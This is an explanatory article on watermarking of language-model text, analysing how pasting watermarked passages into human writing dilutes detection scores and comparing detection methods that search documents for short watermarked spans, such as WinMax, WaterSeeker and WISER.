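# Copy-paste dilution of watermarked AI text: how it weakens detection and how detectors search for short watermarked passages

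## How does surrounding human text hide a watermark?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words. Readers cannot see the pattern, but anyone with the secret key can test a text for it. Each token (a word or part of a word) supplies a little evidence, and a few hundred tokens together usually supply enough. If someone pastes a watermarked paragraph into a long human-written document, the paragraph keeps its pattern, but a whole-document test, which computes one score over every token, may not detect it. This loss of detection strength is called dilution. Researchers study it by placing watermarked passages inside human-written text, which they call a copy-paste attack.

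Several large providers now watermark their text, largely because the EU AI Act requires them to make it identifiable by machine. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) names two deployments, Google's SynthID-Text in Gemini and the watermark in recent Claude models. Google's researchers compared watermarked with ordinary output across nearly twenty million live Gemini responses, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) confirms that the company uses a version of the same method, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced in an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was extending its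 marking to text in the EU. API customers could opt in at once, and ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU was to follow within weeks, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). Models already on the market had until December 2 to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

### The red-green watermark and its z-score

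Dilution is easiest to follow in the red-green watermark. John Kirchenbauer's group at the University of Maryland introduced it in January 2023, and Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, then tested how well it holds up when people edit, rephrase or mix the text. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token from them. The watermark changes the scores just before the draw:

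1. A function combines the secret key with the preceding token, or with several preceding tokens, into a seed for a random number generator.
2. The generator marks a fraction γ of the vocabulary green and leaves the rest red. The same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same green list.
3. The program adds a constant δ, the logit bias, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

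Kirchenbauer's group mostly used a green fraction of γ = 0.25 and a bias of δ = 2, and chose each green list from the single preceding token. A bias of 2 multiplies the odds of green against red by about 7.4. When the model has many roughly equal options, the green quarter of the vocabulary holds about a quarter of the probability, and the bias raises the chance of drawing a green token from 0.25 to about 0.71. When the model is almost certain of the next token, the bias changes very little. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, which only "Mathematica" can continue. Claude's watermark works differently but has the same limit. A typical passage mixes both kinds of position, so its green rate lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.71. The worked example below uses 0.5.

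Detection requires the key but not the model. The detector goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at each position from the tokens before it, and counts how many tokens are green. A human writer knows nothing of the lists, so each human token has a chance of about γ of being green. In T such tokens one expects γT greens, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1−γ)T), just as with T tosses of a weighted coin. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that expectation:

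z = (greens − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

A 150-token passage with 75 green tokens has a z-score of about 7.1, because unwatermarked text of that length would contain 37.5 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3. A detector that flags every score above 4 will wrongly flag roughly 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked documents.

Gumbel-max schemes, the other main family, use the key to assign every candidate token a pseudo-random number R between 0 and 1, instead of using a green list. The sampler favours tokens with a high R, and the detector adds up −ln(1−R) over the text (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *TextSeal*). In unwatermarked text, this score averages 1 per token with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in the total again grows with the square root of the length and dilution works the same way.

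The deployed detectors share this structure. SynthID-Text averages per-token scores. The detector for textGrain, OpenAI's scheme, sums them (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026, *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*).

### The dilution formula

Now put a span, an unbroken run of L watermarked tokens, inside a document of N tokens. Tokens in the span are green at rate g, and the N − L human tokens around it are green at rate γ. The expected number of greens is Lg + (N − L)γ, which rearranges to γN + L(g − γ). Subtract the γN that chance predicts for the whole document, divide by the standard deviation for N tokens, and the result is

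expected z = L(g − γ) / √(γ(1−γ)N)

Surrounding human text lowers the detection score by adding noise, which increases the score's denominator. The numerator, the surplus of green tokens, stays the same on average.

With γ = 0.25, g = 0.5 and L = 150, the surplus is 37.5 green tokens however long the document gets. The standard deviation is 5.3 tokens for the span alone, 10.6 for a document of 600 tokens and 33.5 for one of 6,000. The expected z therefore falls from 7.1 for the span alone to 3.5 in a document of 600 tokens, 2.2 in one of 1,500 and 1.1 in one of 6,000. It drops below the threshold of 4 once the document passes about 469 tokens, or roughly a page, when there are just over two human tokens for each watermarked one.

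The formula does not depend on position, so one block of 150 watermarked tokens gives the document the same expected score as three scattered blocks of 50, apart from a small loss at the start of each block. The first token of a pasted block now follows a human-written token instead of the one it was generated after, so the detector rebuilds the wrong green list and the token counts as green only by chance. This affects one token per block when the seed uses one preceding token, and a few more when it uses several.

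### Longer documents can help or hurt

Whether watermark detection improves with length in a document that mixes human and watermarked text depends on what stays fixed as the document grows.

If the watermarked share s = L/N stays fixed, as in a report where every section contains some model-written text, the formula becomes s(g − γ)√N / √(γ(1−γ)), and the score now grows with the square root of the length. At a share of 25%, the expected z is 3.5 in 600 tokens and 7.1 in 2,400, and it reaches 4 at 768 tokens. At a share of 10%, it reaches 4 at 4,800 tokens. A general rule in the 2023 paper gives the same numbers. If tokens are a fraction ε more likely to be green than chance predicts, Kirchenbauer and colleagues expect a detection after (1 − γ)z² / (γε²) tokens. A 25% share raises the document's green rate from 0.25 to 0.3125, so ε is 0.25 and the rule gives 768 tokens.

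If the watermarked span stays fixed and only the human text grows, as when a student pastes one generated paragraph into a thesis, the whole-document z-score falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the total length. Quadrupling the length halves the score, which keeps falling toward zero as more human text is added.

The copy-paste conditions in the 2023 experiments fix the watermarked share at 25% or 10% of the document, so longer documents contain more watermarked text. Good results on long documents in those conditions therefore don't show that a detector would find a single watermarked paragraph in a thesis.

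### Dilution compared with paraphrasing

Paraphrasing also lowers the z-score, but it does so by replacing watermarked tokens. Each new token is green only by chance, and it changes the seed for the next token, so that token's colour is reset too. Paraphrasing therefore shrinks the numerator in the formula, while copying and pasting leaves the numerator unchanged and increases N.

Some statistical models treat dilution and paraphrasing alike. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee represent human edits, paraphrasing and mixing with human text by a single number, the probability that a given position still carries the watermark. This is reasonable for a detector that sums over the whole document, because the sum doesn't depend on position. But it leaves out that the surviving tokens in pasted text are next to each other, which a better detector can use. Testing only the 150 watermarked tokens in a 6,000-token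 document would give a z-score of 7.1 again, though the same method can't recover the score of a thoroughly paraphrased passage. WinMax, which Kirchenbauer's group designed for pasted text, scores every continuous window of a document and keeps the highest z-score.

Most people who mix AI text with their own writing aren't trying to evade a detector, so "attack" is a slightly misleading word. They ask a chatbot for a paragraph of background, put it where it belongs and write the rest themselves. Blanchet and colleagues treat rewriting, insertion and deletion as what normally happens to generated text. Anthropic warns users that a watermark may be undetectable once the text is "mixed into other writing". Proofreading is the extreme case, because when Claude corrects just the grammar of someone's essay, only the corrections can carry the watermark. Anthropic acknowledges that there may be too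 few corrections for the watermark to be detected.

### Measuring the damage

The false positive rate, one of three accuracy measures that recur in this literature, is the share of unwatermarked texts that a detector wrongly flags. When a detector runs one test on each whole document, the rate is per document. When it tests many windows within a document, researchers have to state whether the rate applies to each window or to the document. The formulas for this rate assume ideal conditions, so careful evaluators check it on real text. In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds by scoring 10,000 unwatermarked answers under ten different keys.

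The true positive rate is the share of texts containing watermarked tokens that the detector flags. It means little without the false positive rate. According to Rijo, OpenAI's watermark is detected in about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. TextSeal2 detected 91% of 200-token answers from one open model at a stricter rate of 0.1%. Those answers had no human text around them.

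AUC, the third measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores above a randomly chosen unwatermarked one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but this is also its weakness, since anyone who uses a detector has to pick one.

The worked example shows how much these measures can differ. The table compares each document with unwatermarked ones of the same length. It treats tokens as independent and approximates the counts with a normal distribution. Real text doesn't fit these assumptions exactly, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

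| Document containing a 150-token span | Expected z | True positive rate at a threshold of 4 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens (the span alone) | 7.1 | over 99% | over 0.99 |
| 600 tokens | 3.5 | 33% | 0.99 |
| 1,500 tokens | 2.2 | 4% | 0.94 |
| 6,000 tokens | 1.1 | 0.2% | 0.78 |

The detector has an AUC of 0.94, but at a threshold of 4 it misses 24 of every 25 watermarked documents of 1,500 tokens. Lowering the threshold to about 2.3 raises the true positive rate to roughly 46%, but it also raises the false positive rate to 1%, so a university that tested 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100.

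## What did Kirchenbauer and colleagues test, and what did they find?

In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues pasted watermarked passages into human-written documents and measured how well a detector could still distinguish the results from unwatermarked text. They generated most of the watermarked text with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, a small and old model by today's standards, using prompts from C4, a public collection of web pages. They sampled at temperature 0.7, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, so the watermark changes fewer token choices. They set the green fraction to 0.25 and the bias to 2. Unless they note otherwise, each measurement used more than 500 watermarked and more than 500 unwatermarked texts, all within 25 tokens of the stated length.

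Their scores are specific to LLaMA and the settings they used. Text from a model with more predictable next tokens would score lower at every length. The way the score depends on document length and watermarked share should carry over to other models, because it follows from arithmetic and has little to do with LLaMA.

In the copy-paste attack, Kirchenbauer and colleagues inserted into human writing one or three watermarked spans that together made up 25% or 10% of the finished document. CP-3-10% means three spans totaling 10% of the text, so a 1,000-token document contains three spans of about 33 tokens each and 900 tokens of human writing. This is the harshest combination, and in a 200-token document it leaves three spans of about seven tokens each, on which any detector would probably do poorly.

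Kirchenbauer and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the green list. LeftHash uses the single preceding token, as in the worked example. SelfHash uses several neighbouring tokens and the candidate token itself, which makes the rule harder for an outsider to work out. Without any attack, both had an AUC above 0.999 at 200 and 600 tokens.

For comparison, the group had GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a paraphrasing model, rewrite the watermarked text in full. This lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.15 at 200 tokens, and by less than 0.1 when the original had 600. Fourteen graduate students, competing for gift certificates, weakened detection more by rewriting the text by hand, but the detector still needed only about 800 tokens on average to catch their rewrites at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

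### WinMax

To score every continuous window, WinMax first colours the whole document once and records p_k, the number of green tokens among the first k. A window that runs from token i + 1 to token j then contains p_j − p_i green tokens, and

WinMax = max over i < j of [(p_j − p_i) − γ(j − i)] / √(γ(1−γ)(j − i))

The expression after "max" is the ordinary z-score with the window's length in place of the document's.

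Suppose the 150-token passage from the worked example begins after token 3,000 of a 6,000-token document. If the human text before it has exactly the expected number of green tokens, p_3000 is 750 and p_3150 is 825. The window that covers exactly this passage has 75 green tokens out of 150 and a z-score of 7.1, compared with 1.1 for the whole document. The window doesn't have to match the passage exactly. A 300-token window that contains the whole passage has an expected z-score of 5.0, and so does a 75-token window inside it. In general, if a window is k times too long or too short, its expected z-score is divided by √k.

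WinMax searches many windows in a long document, and some will contain unusually many green tokens by chance, so a threshold of 4 no longer gives the same false positive rate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore calibrated WinMax on unwatermarked text.

WinMax did about as well as the whole-document test at most settings and clearly better when only 10% of the text was watermarked. The dilution formula gives one reason for this, which the table illustrates with expected scores for a 1,000-token document if half the tokens in each span are green, as in the worked example. For three spans, the last column gives the average score of the highest-scoring span.

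| Setting | Whole-document z | z of the best single span |
|---|---|---|
| CP-1-25% | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| CP-3-25% | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| CP-1-10% | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| CP-3-10% | 1.8 | 4.3 |

At a 25% share, the whole-document test already separates the two groups almost completely, so WinMax can improve little on it. At 10%, many human documents reach the same whole-document score by chance, but the best span still stands out. The table also shows that splitting a passage into three barely affects the whole-document test but weakens WinMax, which can no longer fit all the evidence into one short window.

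The drawback was that WinMax gave higher scores to short human texts, since even a short text has some stretch that scores high by chance, and WinMax picks the highest-scoring one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried a run-length test, which compares the lengths of unbroken runs of same-coloured tokens with what chance would produce. In the settings they examined, it did no better than the whole-document test or WinMax.

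### Two AUC figures that conflict

The paper gives two incompatible results for what looks like the same condition. In their introduction, Kirchenbauer and colleagues report an AUC above 0.95 for 150 watermarked tokens in a 600-token passage. In their section on copy-paste attacks they write that, with 25% of the watermark remaining, the AUC drops below 0.7 at 200 tokens and below 0.85 at 600. But 150 out of 600 is 25%. (If they added the 150 tokens to 600 human ones, the share is 20%, which makes the conflict slightly worse.)

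The dilution formula can help to decide between them. If scores in both groups are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between a random watermarked score and a random unwatermarked one has mean z and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, or about Φ(z/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a green rate of 0.5 inside the span, the predictions are:

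| Document length | Reported for "25% remaining" | Predicted at 25% | Predicted at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | below 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 600 tokens | below 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The reported figures seem to match the 10% condition. The match is closer with three spans that each lose their first token, which lowers the 10% predictions to about 0.69 and 0.83, both below the reported ceilings.

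These predictions assume a green rate of 0.5. A weaker watermark would lower all of them, but the predictions for a 25% watermarked share would still be well above the reported AUCs. An AUC above 0.999 on unattacked 200-token texts requires an expected z of at least 4.4. At a fixed length, the expected z is proportional to the watermarked share, so at 25% it is at least 1.1, which gives an AUC of at least about 0.78. The same reasoning gives an AUC of at least 0.91 at 600 tokens.

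Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe the copy-paste attack as having a much stronger effect than machine paraphrasing, which fits a 10% share better than a 25% share. At 200 tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.28 for a 10% share but only about 0.07 for a 25% share, which is within the range they measured for paraphrasing.

Their bar chart of these results lists all the 25% settings before the 10% settings at both lengths. Within each group, the order differs between the two lengths, as expected if they sorted the bars by AUC. This is consistent with 25% being the easier condition, but it doesn't show which bars the figures of 0.7 and 0.85 describe. The 2024 version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, repeats both statements unchanged. We can therefore only infer, though fairly strongly, that the lower figures belong to the 10% condition. For a 25% share at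 600 tokens, "above 0.95" is the safer figure to quote.

### Retrieval, RADAR and DetectGPT

Kirchenbauer and colleagues then put three other kinds of detector through the same attacks, on texts of 1,000 tokens:

- Retrieval requires the provider to store everything its model writes. The detector searches that database for text similar to the document in question.
- RADAR is a classifier that its developers trained against a paraphrasing model, so that it would learn to recognise AI text even after rewriting. The version in this test specialises in Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA.
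- DetectGPT needs no cooperation from the provider. It makes small changes to a passage and checks whether a language model finds the original more probable than the altered copies, as tends to be true of text that a model wrote.

Retrieval matched or beat the watermark against paraphrasing. In the copy-paste settings, the watermark beat retrieval and RADAR at false positive rates under 10%, and WinMax had a clear lead when only 10% of the text was watermarked. DetectGPT did poorly throughout.

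As the text got longer, the watermark's AUC rose steadily under every attack, while retrieval and RADAR improved more slowly and, in some copy-paste settings, got worse. Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute this to the growing amount of surrounding text, which makes the document less similar to the original output. Dilution therefore weakens retrieval too, and retrieval has no equivalent of the √N growth that helps a watermark when the watermarked share stays fixed.

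The detection methods were not compared on equal terms. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that they tested retrieval and DetectGPT with different surrounding text from the one they used for the watermark, which may explain some of the gap in results. RADAR can read only 512 tokens, and they cut every longer document at that point. If the single AI-written span in a 1,000-token document came after the cut, RADAR received only human text. The watermark was also the only method with a windowed search. A retrieval system that looked up each paragraph separately might do much better on pasted text than one that compares whole documents.

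The charts show false positive rates down to 0.1%, which the sample may be too small to estimate reliably. At the minimum sample size of 500 unwatermarked texts, 0.1% is half a text. Unless the sample was much larger, the left-hand edge of each curve depends on one or two documents.

### "Enough tokens"

Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a detector by how much text it needs, and conclude that high-confidence detection "reliably occurs given enough tokens". That conclusion is reasonable for paraphrased text that keeps a slight surplus of green tokens throughout.

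For pasted text, the conclusion depends on the watermarked share staying fixed as the document grows. A document in the 10% condition contains 20 watermarked tokens at a length of 200 tokens, 60 at 600 and 100 at 1,000. If half of those watermarked tokens are green, the predicted AUC of the whole-document test rises from 0.72 to 0.84 and then to 0.90. If the document kept the same 20 watermarked tokens and only the human text grew, the predicted AUC would fall from 0.72 to 0.63 and then to 0.60.

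Kirchenbauer and colleagues produced the curves of AUC against length by scoring longer and longer prefixes of each document. The watermarked share is guaranteed to be 25% or 10% only at full length, because a prefix may stop before the first watermarked span or just after it. The curves are a fair guide to the overall trend, but the exact share is not known at points partway along them.

### Milder tests with the same name

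Later papers also use the term "copy-paste attack" for tests with far less human text. *MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark that also carries a hidden message, such as the identity of the model. Its copy-paste test replaces 10% to 50% of a 400-token passage with unwatermarked text, keeping the total length the same. The hardest case leaves 200 watermarked tokens, while the 2023 condition in which only 10% of the text was watermarked would leave 40 in a passage of that length.

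With half the text replaced, the Gumbel-max version of MirrorMark still detected every watermarked passage at a false positive rate of 1%. The version based on SynthID-Text's sampling method detected 76% or 79%, depending on the detector. Under the normal approximation, 76% corresponds to an expected z of about 3.0. The expected z is proportional to the watermarked share of the text, so cutting that share from 50% to 10% would lower it to about 0.6 and the detection rate to roughly 4%. This is a rough estimate, because MirrorMark's detector also has to work out the message, but it shows that a high detection rate at a 50% share is little evidence of a high rate at 10%.

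Jiang and colleagues also found that a scheme can have a high AUC and still miss most watermarked passages at a low false positive rate. With 20% of the text replaced, RSBH, an older message-carrying scheme they tested for comparison, had an AUC of 0.97. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 8.5% of the watermarked passages, down from 100% before the attack.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PURA*, use an even milder mixture. They add unwatermarked sentences at a ratio of 0.3, in texts of at most 200 tokens, so about 70% of the text remains watermarked. They measure how much of a hidden 36-bit message the detector recovers. PURA recovered more than 85% of the bits under every editing attack they tried, including this one, while guessing would get half right. The result is respectable because recovering a message is harder than detecting a watermark in the same text, but it includes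 no false positive rate and can't be compared with an AUC.

Neither set of scores measures resistance to 90% dilution. Comparing another paper's claim that a watermark is "robust to copy-paste attacks" with the 2023 results requires knowing the share of the text that was watermarked, the number of watermarked tokens and the false positive rate.

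## What does searching for the passage cost, and can it be done faster?

WinMax tests every window in a document, and each test can raise a false alarm. A document of N tokens has N(N + 1)/2 windows, or about 180,000 for a 600-token text and 50 million for a 10,000-token one. A single test needs a z-score threshold of 2.3 for a false positive rate of 1%. A detector that applied this threshold to every window would flag practically every human-written document.

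The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false positive rate for the document by the number of windows. To keep the rate at 1% for a 600-token document, each window may raise a false alarm only once in 18 million tests, so the score threshold is about 5.3. For 10,000 tokens, the limit is once in 5 billion tests and the threshold is about 6.3. The longer document has 277 times as many windows, but its threshold is only about one point higher because very high scores are so rare in unwatermarked text.

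Searching for the passage improves detection much more in long documents than in short ones, even after the Bonferroni correction. At a false positive rate of 1% per document, the whole-document test detects the 150-token passage from the worked example in about 88% of 600-token documents but only 7% of 10,000-token ones. The window that fits the passage exactly exceeds the Bonferroni threshold in about 94% of the 600-token documents and 76% of the 10,000-token ones.

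The true statistical penalty for searching is smaller still, because the Bonferroni correction ignores overlap between windows. Two 150-token windows that start one token apart share 149 tokens, so their scores are nearly the same. *WaterSeeker* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran WinMax on 300 human-written Wikipedia texts of 10,000 tokens, with a target false positive rate of one in a million per window. With 50 million windows per text, that rate predicts an average of 50 false alarms per text, but WinMax flagged only 5 of the 300 texts. Most texts have no false alarms, while in a few, a single stretch that scores high by chance can push thousands of overlapping windows over the threshold.

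### Short windows and repeated phrases

These thresholds are based on a normal distribution of scores, which is badly wrong for very short windows. At a green fraction of 0.25, eight green tokens in a row have a z-score of 4.9. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a score that high is about 1 in 2 million, but the true chance of eight greens in a row is 0.25⁸, or 1 in 65,536. About one in nine unwatermarked documents of 10,000 tokens contains such a run. The problem is milder at a green fraction of 0.5, where the same run has a z-score of only 2.8.

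One solution is to compute the exact binomial probability for short windows, as Pan and colleagues do below 200 tokens. Another is to set a minimum window length. *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) starts at 32 tokens, and Sander and colleagues set a default minimum of 50 for TextSeal, Meta's Gumbel-max watermark. This also reduces the number of windows, but makes shorter passages harder to find.

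Repeated phrases can cause false alarms at any length. The key and the preceding tokens determine each token's colour, so a phrase that happens to be green is green again each time it appears. A contract that repeats a defined term forty times may therefore add the same coincidence to the z-score forty times.

Zhao and colleagues' search tests only about 180 windows in a 3,000-token text. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per window, it should flag at most about 0.2% of human-written texts. In their tests of the red-green watermark with Llama, it flagged 3.4% of news-like web texts and 6.8% of scientific ones. The 0.2% figure is the Bonferroni limit, which holds however the windows overlap, so the real rate per window must have been much higher than the nominal one.

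Repetition is the most likely reason. Zhao and colleagues' formula for the red-green test counts every token, including repeats. For Unigram, a watermark with one fixed green list, they counted each distinct token once, and the search flagged only 0.2% of the web texts even at a nominal rate ten times higher. Sander and colleagues similarly score each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once.

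### Calibration

Since the formulas can be this far off, a window search needs to be calibrated by running the complete search on many human-written documents, recording the highest score in each, and setting the threshold so that only an acceptable share of the documents exceeds it. The documents should be similar in length, language and subject to those the detector will check, because longer texts have more windows and some kinds of writing are more repetitive.

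Measuring the false-alarm rate accurately takes a lot of text. WinMax's five false alarms in 300 documents are compatible with any true rate from about 0.5% to 3.8%. Even zero false alarms in 300 would only show that the rate is probably below about 1%. Pan and colleagues ran their faster search, WaterSeeker, on 10,000 simulated documents of random colours and measured a rate of 0.54%, compared with 1.7% on the 300 Wikipedia texts. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the simulation probably underestimates the rate for real writing, because random colours contain no repeated phrases.

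Sander and colleagues used far more text, a million human-written Wikipedia passages, and found no more false positives than their formulas predict. But each passage had only 256 tokens, and they scored it as a whole, so the false positive rate of TextSeal's window search still depends on the Bonferroni correction and on the formulas staying accurate inside every window.

A detector can also calibrate on the suspect document itself. In *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, Li, Li and Zhang score a text with the real key and then with many random keys. Human-written text has no connection to any of the keys, so the real key's highest window score has only a 1 in 100 chance of beating those of 99 random keys. This gives a false-positive rate for the whole document without a Bonferroni correction, and repeated phrases should widen the range of scores for every key alike. However,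 a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 999 random keys and 1,000 searches, which is practical only if each search is fast.

### Running time

WinMax's running time grows at least as fast as the square of the document's length, because doubling the length quadruples the number of windows. Pan and colleagues report 1,632 seconds (27 minutes) for a 10,000-token text with a red-green watermark. Zhao and colleagues report 3,644 seconds per text, although their standard texts had only 3,000 tokens.

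Much of this time probably comes from how the search is programmed. Pan and colleagues' pseudocode scores every window from scratch. With running totals of the green tokens, each window would take only a few arithmetic operations, and a compiled program could get through 50 million windows in about a second. The quadratic growth would still eventually be a problem, because a 100,000-token book has 5 billion windows and a provider may have millions of documents to check.

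Zhao and colleagues describe two early proposals for finding watermarked passages inside longer texts. In a 2023 talk, Scott Aaronson, who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, proposed scoring each interval by squaring the sum of its token scores, dividing by its length and subtracting a constant. The detector looks for the set of intervals with the highest total, and the constant ensures that adding a weak interval lowers that total. Aaronson reduced the running time for a text of N tokens from N² to N^1.5. In the same year, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir showed how to detect any continuous watermarked substring that contains enough entropy, meaning enough places where the model had a real choice of words. Their test takes time proportional to N².

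### Testing fewer windows

Most of the 50 million windows are nearly identical, so a detector can skip almost all of them. Zhao and colleagues' Geometric Cover Detector (GCD) divides the text into consecutive windows of 32 tokens, then divides it again into windows of 64, 128 and so on. Every watermarked passage of reasonable length contains a complete window at least a quarter as long as the passage. Since the z-score grows with the square root of the length, that window's expected score is at least half that of a window that matches the passage exactly.

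At a false positive rate of 3.4% per document, GCD detected 91% of the web texts with a 300-token red-green passage, and the whole-document test detected 60%. In a test with Unigram, GCD's detection rate stayed at about 73% as the documents grew from 3,000 to 18,000 tokens around a passage of fixed length. But Zhao and colleagues also kept the threshold for each window fixed, and they did not measure the resulting risk of a false alarm. The longest documents had about six times as many windows as the shortest, so that risk was up to six times as high.

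TextSeal's search also uses windows of doubling length, starting at 64 tokens, but each window overlaps the next by half. A 10,000-token document has about 600 windows. The program ranks them by total score and computes exact probabilities only for the top candidates. It selects the most significant window, blanks it out and searches again, finding at most five regions.

Each added region must add enough evidence to offset a larger correction, because there are many more ways to choose three windows out of 600 than to choose one. The program therefore runs three tests (the whole document, the best single window and the best combination of regions), keeps the strongest result and multiplies its p-value by three. This barely weakens detection of a fully watermarked document.

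A coarse grid can improve detection when both searches use Bonferroni thresholds. In the worked example with a 10,000-token document, TextSeal's grid and its factor of three require a z-score of about 4.4 at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 6.3 for WinMax, which searches all windows. If the 150-token passage lines up badly with the grid, the best window still has an expected score of about 5.5, compared with 7.1 for a perfect fit. The grid therefore lowers the expected score by at most 1.6, which is less than the 1.9 drop in the threshold. Calibrating WinMax on human text would lower its threshold and reduce or reverse this advantage.

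### Finding the edges

GCD can show that a document contains watermarked text, but its fixed windows rarely match the watermarked passage. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the match by dividing the overlap between the detected passage and the true one by all the text they cover together. GCD's IoU was only 0.39.

Zhao and colleagues developed the Adaptive Online Locator (AOL) to find the edges of a watermarked passage more precisely. It treats each token's score as a noisy measurement and smooths it. Averaging over a longer stretch removes more noise but blurs the edges, so AOL combines averages over several lengths. It goes through the text in order, so it has little to average at the start. To compensate, it treats the text as a circle, begins at ten random points and averages the results. It then marks every token whose smoothed score exceeds a threshold.

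AOL took 2.18 seconds per text and reached an IoU of 0.72, compared with 0.98 for WinMax. For a 300-token passage, an IoU of 0.72 could mean that AOL marked the whole passage plus about 118 human-written tokens, or only 215 of the 300 tokens. The first error matters more if someone plans to use the marked sentences to accuse a writer.

Li and colleagues look for the edges of watermarked passages directly. They compute a p-value for a 20-token window around each token, using random keys as described above. These p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 in human text and cluster near 0 in watermarked text. The program compares the p-values before and after each possible edge, repeats this within many shorter stretches of text, and gives priority to the shortest stretch that shows a significant change.

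The tests used 500-token texts from 100 prompts, with at least half of each text watermarked, so dilution was mild. With inverse transform sampling, one of the watermarks tested, the program also found false boundaries in fully watermarked texts, because the watermark was weak in places and a weak stretch looks like a human insertion.

### Rough location, then a local search

WaterSeeker avoids most of the search by first finding roughly where the passage is. It averages the token scores over a sliding window of 50 tokens and marks the places where the average is more than halfway from the document's mean to the mean of its 20 highest windows. It joins nearby marked places into stretches, then tries up to 50 starting points and 50 end points for each stretch. It therefore tests at most 2,500 windows per stretch, regardless of the document's length, so the total time grows roughly in proportion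 to that length.

Pan and colleagues inserted one watermarked span of 100 to 400 tokens into each of 300 Wikipedia texts of 10,000 tokens, using three watermark strengths. They report F1, which combines the share of watermarked texts found with the share of flagged texts that were watermarked. The table shows their red-green results alongside those from Zhao and colleagues' timing test. The timing test used stronger watermarks on average, so the IoU figures are comparable only within each test.

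| Test | Method | Time per text | Detection | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | WinMax, every window length | 1,632 s | F1 0.885 | 0.71 |
| Pan and colleagues | WinMax, every 50th length | 34 s | F1 0.868 | 0.67 |
| Pan and colleagues | WaterSeeker | 1.75 s | F1 0.872 | 0.68 |
| Zhao and colleagues | WinMax, every window length | 3,644 s | 99% found | 0.98 |
| Zhao and colleagues | WinMax, every 100th length | 34 s | 99% found | 0.79 |
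| Zhao and colleagues | GCD | 1.24 s | 99% found | 0.39 |
| Zhao and colleagues | AOL | 2.18 s | 99% found | 0.72 |

WaterSeeker loses very little accuracy in exchange for its speed, but so does the crude shortcut of trying only every 50th window length. The whole-document test had an F1 of 0.03. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the whole-document test flagged no human texts while WinMax flagged 1.7% of them, so a lower threshold would have been reasonable. Even at a 1% false positive rate, though, the whole-document test would find a 250-token span only about 14% of the time if 75% of the span's tokens were green (50% would be expected by chance).

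Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025), in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, also start with a rough location. Their method, WISER, works in four steps:

1. It cuts the text into about √N blocks of √N tokens, so a 2,500-token text has 50 blocks of 50.
2. It keeps the blocks whose scores exceed a threshold based on the highest block score expected in unwatermarked text.
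3. It joins neighbouring blocks, discards short leftovers and extends each remaining stretch a little at both ends.
4. Within each stretch, it subtracts the average unwatermarked score and a small buffer from every token's score, and picks the interval with the highest total.

The buffer makes a typical human-written token count as slightly negative, so extending the interval into human text lowers the total. Stopping before the watermarked passage ends also lowers it. The running time is roughly proportional to the length of the text.

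In 2,500-token texts that each contained five passages watermarked with Gumbel-max, WISER's average IoU ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 across six language models. AOL scored 0.65 to 0.87, WaterSeeker 0.47 to 0.52, and Li and colleagues' method 0.38 to 0.46. WaterSeeker may have scored low because it can join separate passages up to 100 tokens apart.

This is strong evidence that WISER finds edges well, but the test had no human-written text, because language models also generated the unwatermarked text between the passages. Every document contained watermarked passages, so the scores do not show how often WISER flags a document that has no watermark. WISER may also miss or merge passages when they, or the gaps between them, are shorter than a block.

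### Reading only some of the tokens

All of these methods score every token. *Query-Efficient Scan-and-Search Watermark Localization* (Wang, Ma and Ma, 2026) proposes BELL, which scores only a sample of them. BELL divides the document into blocks and checks a few tokens in each. It then concentrates on blocks with strong evidence of a watermark, their neighbours, and blocks that a few more tokens could push over the threshold.

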